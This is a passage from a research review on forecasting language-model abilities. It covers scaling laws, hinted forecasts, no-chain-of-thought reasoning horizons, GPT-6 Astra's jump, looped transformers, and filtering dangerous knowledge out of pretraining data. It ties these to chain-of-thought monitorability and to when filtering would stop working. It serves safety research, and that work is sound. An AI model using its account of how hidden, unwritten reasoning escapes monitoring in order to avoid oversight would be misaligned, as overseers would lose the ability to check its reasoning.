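The most direct remedy is to let a weak model try many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers until the model got one or two right or had made about 100,000 attempts. If it needed K attempts to get r right answers, they estimated its success rate as r/K. This method can detect a success rate of one in 100,000, which would appear as zero on an ordinary test.

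Starting from the scaling law for loss, they derived that the success rate p should follow

p ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

so that ln(−ln p) plotted against ln N is a straight line. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used the line to predict a model with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. That was the best of four such predictions. The worst, for guessing film titles from emoji, was about 19% too high. The gap was also short, because these models trained on tokens in proportion to their size, and going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters takes only about 2.6 times as much compute.

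On five of eight other tasks, larger models improved faster than the straight line predicted, so a forecaster using it would have expected the ability too late. Hu and colleagues proved that if a task took a chain of steps, each following the law, larger models would improve more slowly than the line predicted. The usual explanation, that a model must get several steps right at once, therefore doesn't account for these results. They suggest that a model may contain two circuits that can solve the same task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster with size. This fits their data, but they did not look inside the models for the circuits.

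Repeated sampling would work badly for many latent facts. If a question has 1,000 plausible answers, a model that has inferred nothing will still guess the right one about once in 1,000 attempts. Hu's group limited the method to tasks where guessing almost never succeeds.

A forecaster can also teach small models the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only get a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point further. They modelled the loss at which accuracy starts to rise as

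η(n) = k (log n)^a + c

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and c are fitted constants. To forecast an ordinary model, they fitted the curve to fine-tuned ones and then set n to the number of examples in the prompt.

The method was fitted to saved checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, and its forecasts were checked on models with 7 and 13 billion. It could predict the rise in performance from models with 4.3 times less compute on the MMLU exam and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The factor was 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

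These factors are modest, and the test for success was generous, since a forecast counted as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. With Hoffmann's constants, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 13 times as much compute, so a forecast could count as correct and still be badly wrong about scale. Many of the forecasts were much closer. Snell and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve a hard programming test at about 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this prediction because the largest model in the series has 70 billion.

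In a study of filtering, fine-tuning a model on questions about the deleted fact would put the fact back. Researchers would instead have to fine-tune on questions about other latent facts and hope that practice at inferring those carries over to the deleted one.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used 77 public models from 21 families rather than training their own. The models' scores on standard tests were closely related, so three underlying measures, each a weighted mix of the scores, accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which is roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted a sigmoid to predict accuracy on a new task from the three measures.

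One group of researchers pooled model families, which gave them many more points along the curve than any single family could. Using mostly weaker models, they accurately forecast performance on four tasks from the list of supposedly emergent abilities. Forecasts based on compute alone were much less accurate. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This is better evidence than most studies in the field offer, because the researchers could not adjust the method after seeing the answers.

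However, the method needs some models that already score slightly above chance. It also assumes that a model's general ability predicts its ability on the new task. Filtering is meant to break this link, so a curve fitted to unfiltered public models would probably overestimate a filtered model's ability on that task.

Two methods from 2026 extract more information from each prediction. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well a model predicted each token of an expert's written solution. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. They used early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its accuracy on ten tests after 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for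 one from compute, although the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the training histories of other models. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with an average error of 2 points, compared with 3.6 for fitted sigmoids. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 78% of the time, so its stated uncertainty was fairly reliable.

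Both methods followed a training run that had already begun, and compute grows only fivefold between the point where a run is one-fifth complete and its end. Patel and colleagues say they don't know whether their curves hold across models of different sizes. An expert's written solution contains the reasoning, so a model that follows it well may still be unable to do the same reasoning without writing it out.

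### Hinted scaling laws

Instead of measuring failure more finely, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier. They gave models some help, which they could increase gradually, and measured how accuracy changed with both the help and the model's scale. The hint level H is zero for the original test. They used three kinds of hint:

| Hint | What the model gets | What H controls |
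|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The beginning of a correct solution | The share of the solution shown |
| Masking | A correct solution with random words hidden | The share of words left visible |
| Logit mixing | Help from a stronger model, the teacher, in choosing each token | The weight of the teacher's preferences |

For logit mixing, they added the two models' logits, which are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

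s = z_model + H · z_teacher

They removed the final answer from the solutions used for truncation and masking, so that a model couldn't just copy it.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even in models that scored near zero without help. The clearest results came from Delphi, an open model ladder with 12 compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% without help. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Stronger hints had much the same effect as more compute, so the researchers fitted one law to both:

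accuracy(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃))

A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach and B is the lowest. F is a floor that keeps the weakest models at a constant score until the ability begins to appear. The most important constants are β₁ and β₂, because they relate hints to compute. Raising the hint level by one has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. The scores of weak models reveal almost nothing about β₁ unless the models are given hints. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

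The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A scaling law fitted with logit mixing to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. When models trained with up to 10²² FLOP were included, its prediction was still 12 points too low.

The researchers also tested released families of Qwen and Gemma models on AIME, a school maths competition, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Across all the families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. But the ordinary sigmoid is a weak baseline when scores are near zero. It predicted from two small Qwen2.5 models that the largest would score almost 100% on AIME, but the true score was 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models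 was off by 3 points. A more careful baseline predicted the model's loss on written solutions and then converted this into accuracy, but it did no better when it used only the small Delphi models, with errors of 16 to 24 points.

This is strong evidence that failing models contain useful information about larger ones. The size of the improvement is less certain. The 3-point result depended on a good teacher. For Delphi, masking and truncation each gave poor forecasts beyond a tenfold gap in compute, one too low and the other too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. Random variation between training runs also had a large effect on the forecasts. The logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points with three runs for most budgets, but 10.2 points with the ladder's original runs, mostly one per budget.

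Van Adrichem and colleagues made all these forecasts for models that already existed, whereas Ruan's group published forecasts in advance. Van Adrichem's group also excluded from its main results any family in which even the largest model scored zero, because it considered those cases trivial to predict. They still matter for safety, because people would soon ignore a method that keeps predicting abilities that never appear.

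The method also needs a correct solution to every problem, and logit mixing needs a stronger model that splits text into the same tokens. Forecasts were poor when the teachers came from within the released families. All three tests let the models write out their reasoning. If a model instead had to answer a multi-hop question immediately, a hint that revealed the middle step would supply the inference that the researcher wants to measure.

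### Varying the clues to a latent fact

For implicit inference, researchers could put the help in the training data instead of the prompt. They would vary the number of clues that point to a latent fact, fit accuracy as a function of clue level and compute, and use the fit to predict accuracy at the clue level found in real data. This proposal is untested, and the results in the example below are invented.

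The researcher could make up 1,000 latent facts, such as the identity of City 50337, and divide them at random into five groups, with 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 clue documents per fact. No document would state the fact itself. All the clues would go into the same pretraining text, so each model could be tested at every clue level without extra training runs. At 50 tokens each, the clues would total about 14 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the text for a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP.

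Five compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with three runs at each, would cost about $7,000 at the price per FLOP in *Alignment Pretraining*. Careful tuning would cost more. The models would have to answer without written reasoning, and the researcher would compare their answers with those for swapped names, as Treutlein and colleagues did. The law would be the same as before, with the hint level replaced by h, the logarithm of the number of clues:

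accuracy(C, h) = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁ log₁₀C + β₂h + β₃))

If the fit gives β₁ = 0.8 and β₂ = 1.6, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1, then increasing the number of clues tenfold would raise accuracy as much as increasing compute a hundredfold.

| Clues per fact | Accuracy at 10²¹ FLOP | Compute for 50% accuracy | Compute for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²³·⁷ FLOP |
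| 100 | 17% | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵·⁷ FLOP |
| 10 | 4% | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷·⁷ FLOP |

If the real data contained about 100 clues to a deleted fact, models would start getting the fact right half the time at around 10²³ FLOP.

Clues also differ in how explicit they are. A document stating that City 50337 is 20 km from Versailles nearly identifies the city, while one giving its distance from Sydney narrows the possibilities much less. The researcher could give explicitness its own term in the formula. In the coin task, the researcher can even calculate how much evidence each document contains, but nobody can do that for a real collection of laboratory protocols.

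Clues that simply state the fact would not help. Van Adrichem and colleagues show why with a deliberately useless hint which, with probability H, replaces the model's answer with the correct one. The new accuracy is H plus (1 − H) times the old accuracy. All models that score zero without hints therefore have the same curve of accuracy against H, so forecasters cannot use the curves to tell which model is closer to succeeding. Van Adrichem and colleagues also prove that hints add no information whenever the hinted score depends only on the unhinted one. Documents that state a latent fact outright would have nearly the same flaw, because most models could memorise the fact whether or not they could infer it.

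The hardest part would be estimating the clue level of real data. A hinted forecast sets H to zero, which is the original test by definition. But a latent fact with no clues is impossible to infer, so the relevant clue level is somewhere above zero. In the invented example, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three makes the compute forecast wrong by a factor of nine.

A researcher could estimate how many clues to a fact real text contains by deleting a harmless fact from a collection of text, adding different numbers of invented clues to it, and training models on each version. If 100 added clues greatly improve accuracy, the remaining text probably contained far fewer than 100. If they make no difference, the text may already have contained many more, or the models may be too weak to use any clues. The researcher would have to repeat this for many kinds of facts, since the clues to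 one deleted fact may be much better than the clues to another.

The law could also fail because small models cannot use the clues, however many there are. Under truncation, Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the whole solution apart from the answer. The second-step failures in the two-hop experiments are more worrying, because more clues about a fact might not prevent them. If larger models overcome these failures by a different mechanism, a curve fitted to small models would not predict the change.

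Before trusting a forecast, a researcher could check whether compute and clues trade off at a fixed rate. If they do, the lines of equal accuracy on a plot of log compute against clue level should be straight and parallel. The researcher could then publish a forecast, with an error range, for a model ten times larger than any in the fit, and train that model to see whether the forecast was right.

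## How well did forecasts of reasoning without written steps hold up?

The two forecasts specific enough to check held up badly, because models learned to reason without written steps sooner than the forecasters expected. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, but by the end of 2025 some did it reliably. A more careful forecast in 2026 extrapolated seven years of measurements to the end of the decade, and within months one new model reached roughly the level predicted for 2030. These forecasts are the best test so far of whether anyone can forecast a form of implicit inference, because nobody has a comparable record for latent facts inferred during training.

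### What controlled tests suggested

A forecaster who relied on controlled experiments would also have expected slow progress. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine separately learned facts only when one of the facts was real. In this easier test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts that tied invented people to real things, such as a woman whose favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language.

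The models recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. If they had always combined the two facts when they recalled both, they would have answered about 64% of the joint questions correctly. They answered about 20% correctly, so they combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where they had both.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how a model represents the middle entity. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, but the model needs Hay as an input to look up where Hay was born, and the internal form that suits one role may not suit the other. This might also explain why models do better with real facts. Scala appears in all sorts of positions in pretraining text, so the model has probably learned to use it in both roles. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they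 left open how the ability changes with model size.

Questions made entirely of real facts have a different problem, because the model may have seen the two ends of the chain together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They dropped any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared in the same training text, and removed cases that a model could get right by guessing a common answer.

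The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the middle step was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The same models would score about 43% on a test with equal numbers of country and year questions, and 12.5% on a test with nine year questions for every country question. A single score for "two-hop reasoning" therefore depends heavily on which questions the test includes.

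### Gao's prediction

Gao turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market. In the easier one, a model must add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. In the harder one, it must add the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death, then name the element with that atomic number. Gao expected models to fail at this kind of question until at least 2026 if they had to answer immediately.

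Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder question, Opus 4.5 failed every time. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in 20% of attempts. This rose to 80% when the prompt also contained filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no content (here, the numbers from 1 to 300).

Both questions had been public for three years, so a model could have memorised the answers. New questions of the same two kinds are a better check. On questions that require adding two remembered numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. On questions that also require using the sum to look something up, they scored 7% and 36%. So Gao was plainly wrong about the first kind and only partly wrong about the second. In September 2026, months after the market should have closed, the researcher Subramani found it still unsettled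 at 68%.

A larger question set from January 2026, which chains real facts, shows why the prediction looked sensible in 2023. A typical two-hop question is "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
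| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, did barely better than guessing on the two-hop questions. Less than three years later, Gemini 3 Pro got most of them right. But Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so a forecaster who had looked only at Anthropic's models could have concluded that the ability had stopped improving.

Filler tokens account for a good part of the best scores. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Filler tokens contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel. They do not allow a longer sequence of steps, because information at every position still has to pass through the same layers. There is a small chance that the Gemini scores are too high, because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. The tester had to suppress it with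 a workaround and might have missed some hidden reasoning.

Every model was at or near chance on four hops. If Gemini's accuracy had kept falling at the rate it fell between two hops and three, its four-hop accuracy would have been about 19%. The four-hop questions may have used harder facts, but drops like this make low scores hard to extrapolate.

Most of the difficulty seems to come from retrieving facts from memory. When the prompt included a table of possible answers for each hop and repeated the problem several times, Opus 4.5 solved all the two-hop and three-hop problems and more than 75% of the four-hop problems. Models were also better at adding several remembered numbers, which they can retrieve in parallel, than at following a chain of the same length.

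### Seven years of trend

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published in 2026 as *Think Fast*, measures a much broader range of skills than multi-hop questions do. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included maths, coding, general knowledge and puzzles. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

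They expressed the results as a no-CoT time horizon, the time a person needs for tasks that the model solves half the time. To find it, they fitted a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

where t is the time a person takes, p is the model's success rate, h is the horizon and a measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. For some benchmarks they had real human times or ran small trials, and for the rest they relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7.

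GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Extending the central trend gave about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by how many tokens of written reasoning the model o3-mini needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days. Dropping any single model made little difference, and the doubling times for separate subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days. The horizon for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning had doubled faster, every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, when most of the gains began to come from written reasoning.

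The forecast was about as good as trend forecasts get in this field, with a long record, a public numerical prediction and an error range. However, the error range covers only uncertainty about the slope of one steady exponential, not the possibility that developers change how they build models. The horizontal axis is also calendar time, which has no direct effect on what a model can do.

### GPT-6 Astra

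OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks, testers put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Starting from GPT-5.5's three minutes, that is

log₂(15/3) ≈ 2.3 doublings to log₂(40/3) ≈ 3.7 doublings

At 373 days per doubling, the trend would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years to reach Astra's range. The two models came out about five months apart, and at most about six, since even the earlier GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026. The central trend predicts a horizon of 4 minutes after five months. At the fastest doubling time in the interval, 167 days, it predicts 5.6 minutes, still below Astra's range.

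The size of this jump is much less certain than its direction. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the collection has few long tasks on which it could fail. It also solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles (a similar number game), which people finish in minutes. Because Astra failed on some short tasks and succeeded on long ones, the fitted curve is almost flat.

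For the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gives a slope of a = 0.28 and a horizon of 2.5 hours. Taken literally, this means that Astra, without written reasoning, would solve about 35% of tasks that take a person 25 hours, which is implausible. The curve is also so flat that raising the success rate from 50% to 55% doubles the horizon.

The testers tried to correct this by adding invented benchmarks made of long tasks, on which they assumed that Astra would score zero. The result depends a great deal on how many they added:

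| Treatment of the short-answer benchmarks | Astra's horizon | Equivalent in years of trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 hours | 5.8 |
| Add three invented benchmarks (4, 8 and 16 hours) | 43 minutes | 3.9 |
| Add ten invented benchmarks (2 to 96 hours) | 19 minutes | 2.7 |
| Remove benchmarks with nearly uniform scores | 9 minutes | 1.7 |

The invented zeros are hard to defend as measurements, because Astra's real results give no sign that it would fail every task longer than two hours, and it might well succeed at some. But without the zeros, the horizon estimate is absurd. Astra does not seem to have a well-defined horizon on this collection, and "15 to 40 minutes" is best read as an informed guess.

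The jump nearly disappears in some analyses of the data. Astra's results varied enough on sixteen benchmarks to estimate a separate horizon for each, and these ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. The median was only two or three minutes for the short-answer benchmarks, and about four with the three longer-answer benchmarks included, which is close to GPT-5.5's overall horizon of three minutes. This comparison is biased against Astra, however, because it excludes the benchmarks Astra had mastered, while GPT-5.5's overall figure includes the ones it had mastered. GPT-5.5's 95% interval was also very wide, from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so the two models' intervals overlap completely.

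Comparing the two models on the same questions avoids most of these problems, because it needs no curve and no human times.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
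| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average gain was 19.5 percentage points. This is strong evidence of a real and unusually large improvement. The horizon is so uncertain because it depends on the slope of the fitted curve. Starting from 50%, a gain of 19.5 points multiplies the horizon by about 4 with the steeper slope from the fit with ten invented benchmarks, and by about 20 with the flatter slope from the original fit.

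ARC-AGI-2 is the most striking case for a forecaster, because GPT-5.5's score of 1% gave no useful indication that the next generation would reach 55%. Finer measurements, such as the probability GPT-5.5 assigned to correct answers, might have revealed partial progress, but *Think Fast* tracked success rates.

Astra is still reliable only on short tasks. Under both the original fit and the one with ten invented benchmarks, it has an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about 60 to 90 seconds. But immediate answers may understate what it can do without written reasoning. When testers added 500 counting tokens to the competition maths questions, its score rose from 77% to about 90%.

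### Did Astra simply know the answers?

Several of the benchmarks are public, so Subramani at first suspected contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers had got into the training data. Subramani wrote new multi-hop questions to check. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, were each given 24 prompts and produced 540 answers each. The service reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers, and Astra never did worse than Sol.

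One group of questions works as a ladder. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and the inventor is the one after whom a certain airport is named. The questions differ in how they identify the city that the airport serves:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
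| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These chains have probably never been written down, so memorised answers probably don't explain Astra's lead. Astra may have learned some neighbouring links together, such as the river and the capital, and skipped a step, but Sol should have been able to do the same. With only 20 to 50 attempts at each question, the gap between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, while the drop to 20% is probably real.

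Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. These estimates rest on a few hand-picked questions and informal counts of the hops, but they are consistent with the large improvement in the benchmark results. The questions also show how misleading the time horizon can be. A person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the ones that defeat Astra, far less than the time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The conversion into human time depends on the kind of task, and people follow a chain of remembered facts fairly easily, while models do it badly.

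Contamination could still have inflated some benchmark scores. The new questions rule it out only as the explanation for the improvement in chaining facts.

### Better pretraining

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to better models. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is too vague to test. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), found that no-CoT reasoning improves as the perplexity of the base model (the model after pretraining but before further training) falls, and that some architecture changes also improve it.

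Perplexity is another way to state the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 to 6.7. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the finished model's no-CoT ability.

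If this is right, *Think Fast* should have based its forecast on pretraining loss instead of date. A developer that greatly improves pretraining in one step will jump several years ahead of the trend over time, although the new model's no-CoT ability may be exactly what its loss predicts. Loss is also the quantity that scaling laws predict best. A developer could forecast its next model's loss from small runs, then use the relation between loss and no-CoT ability to estimate that ability.

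That would be a real improvement, but a correlation across past models doesn't show how steep the relation is beyond the best of them. Perplexities are also comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into the same tokens, so outsiders can't easily put different companies' models on one curve. draganover asks all frontier laboratories to publish their perplexities together with their no-CoT horizons, which would at least let others check each company's curve.

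### Running the same layers twice

The other main explanation is Astra's architecture. Just before the launch, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes the input through the same layers more than once. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The machine-learning writer Raschka thinks the report is very likely correct, but that better training recipes and data did more for Astra's overall performance.

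Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers. After the first pass, the result goes back to layer 1 and through all 22 layers again. This takes nearly as much computation as 44 separate layers but less memory, because the model stores the parameters of only 22.

Responding to the reports about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of its calculation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted by Raschka). That seems to limit how much looping could matter, because twice the depth should allow at most about twice as many steps. Subramani disagrees, arguing that a second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers.

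A simple calculation, which is not a measurement of any model, supports this objection. Suppose that a question chains k facts, each stored in one layer, and that their layers are in random order. In a single pass the model can use the facts only if they happen to be stored in the order of the chain, which has a probability of 1/k!. With a second pass through the same layers, it can start again at the bottom once. It then succeeds if the order goes back down at most once, and the probability of that is

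(2^k − k) / k!

| Facts in the chain | One pass | Two passes through the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

One extra pass moves the 50% point from two facts to four. Doubling the number of ordinary layers would not help in this calculation, because the order of the facts would be just as random. So two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how well they chain facts.

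The pattern looks a lot like the difference between Sol and Astra. That is a reason to take looping seriously, but also to be suspicious, because the assumptions are crude. Real models store many facts in several places, and only part of Astra reportedly loops. When Balesni and colleagues put invented facts into the right order, their models still failed, so order is not the only obstacle. The grokking experiments on composition do give some direct support from small models. In those experiments, a transformer whose upper and lower halves shared parameters slowly learned to combine facts that an ordinary one never could.

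Other work that Raschka reviews fits the idea that looping helps a model use facts but not store them. In experiments from 2025, reusing layers improved multi-step maths but barely changed how much information the model memorised. In experiments from September 2026, looped models reached the same loss as ordinary ones with 7–18% less training compute. Under the Hoffmann group's scaling law, even an 18% saving is equivalent to cutting the avoidable loss by only about 3%. If looping made a large difference to Astra, lower perplexity was probably not the reason.

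The public evidence doesn't show whether pretraining or looping explains the jump. Astra differs from its predecessors in its training and probably in its architecture, and OpenAI's study reports that both matter. To find out, someone would have to train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same loss on the same data and compare how many facts each can chain. If pretraining explains the jump, a curve based on loss should have predicted it. If looping does, a curve fitted to ordinary models would have missed it however good the data were, and the same could happen with the next change in architecture.

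### How deep can a model plan without writing?

Only a few months earlier, a careful study had suggested the opposite. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many steps ahead a model can plan in a single forward pass. It used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model was told which branch end was the target and had to name the first point on the path from the centre to it. Nothing near the centre distinguished the branches, so a model that scored above chance must have traced the whole branch.

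| Model | Method | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen 3 32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but managed only two more steps. Larger models did much better with many branches, but hardly better with long ones. When the branches became one step longer, models went from near-perfect scores to scores no better than guessing.

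The models were limited mostly by what they could discover during training. Those trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, but models trained only on shorter branches could afterwards handle up to eight steps. The difference arises because a model gets no credit in training for working out five steps of six. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the path, the models learned to solve branches of 20 steps in 20 training updates.

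A model's failure to learn a task directly is weak evidence that it can't do the task. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues discuss, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mix of easy and hard graphs, and the models learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead. Ordinary pretraining text also mixes easy and hard cases, so it may teach a model a step that it can later repeat, as the mixed graphs did.

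Xu and colleagues thought the limit was unlikely to vanish in the strongest models of the time. They could not test Astra, which later followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. Those chains have a single path and no branches to choose between, so Astra's result does not refute the ceiling on star graphs. But it does make seven a poor guide to what newer models can do. Some kind of limit remains, since Astra scored 20% on the longest airport question.

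### Inference made during training

None of these results measures whether a model infers latent facts during training. A model could get much better at chaining facts it already has without improving at combining scattered evidence to infer a new one. This is quite likely if looping caused most of Astra's improvement, since looping seems to add little to what a model stores.

Reasoning without written steps may still be connected to implicit inference, because a model in pretraining predicts each token in one forward pass, much as it must in a no-CoT test. For example, learning that City 50337 is Paris lowers the model's loss only if it can also calculate the distance from Paris to Sydney within that pass. A model that can do more in one pass could therefore use more latent facts, and might learn them for that reason. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on the city task fits this idea, but nobody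 seems to have tested it.

The multi-hop studies also cast doubt on fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining. Models failed completely to combine two facts learned in fine-tuning, while Gemini 3 Pro combined real facts from pretraining most of the time. The models and questions differed, but Balesni and colleagues saw the same contrast, though smaller, within Llama 3 8B. If this also holds for latent facts, the fine-tuning experiments understate what models infer in pretraining, perhaps by a lot.

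For now, a forecast of inductive out-of-context reasoning would rest on only two pairs of models. In *Think Fast*, Ward and colleagues had 14 models over seven years, and their forecast still failed at the next major release. A forecast of inductive reasoning could also err in the opposite direction, because latent facts could prove harder to infer than expected. A forecaster should at least plot the ability against loss instead of date, and repeat the measurement whenever the architecture changes. An inexpensive first test would be to run the city task on looped and ordinary models with the same loss. This would show whether the kind of change that may have produced Astra's jump also affects inference during training.

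## When would filtering the training data stop working?

Filtering already fails when the model can look up the missing information while it answers. No published experiment has found the point at which it fails for models that rely only on what they learned in training. In models with up to about 7 billion parameters, filtering removes most of the unwanted knowledge, and so far the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened as models get larger. But these models are tiny compared with frontier models and probably too weak to infer much. The one public result from a very large model, on hacking skills, is much less encouraging.

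### How a filter chooses what to remove

The filter that needs the least compute searches for keywords. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract about 6,000 terms from papers on sensitive biology, then searched more than 400 million documents for them. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A second stage can check the rest with a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be about the unwanted subject. Because so few documents reach the classifier, this stage took less than 1% of the training compute.

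Deleting whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, labels each token instead. A word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, so their classifier reads the text on both sides of it. They tried both loss masking, where the model still reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them, and removal, where a blank placeholder replaces them. Removal is safer against implicit inference because a model that reads the unwanted tokens as context may still learn from them.

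Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

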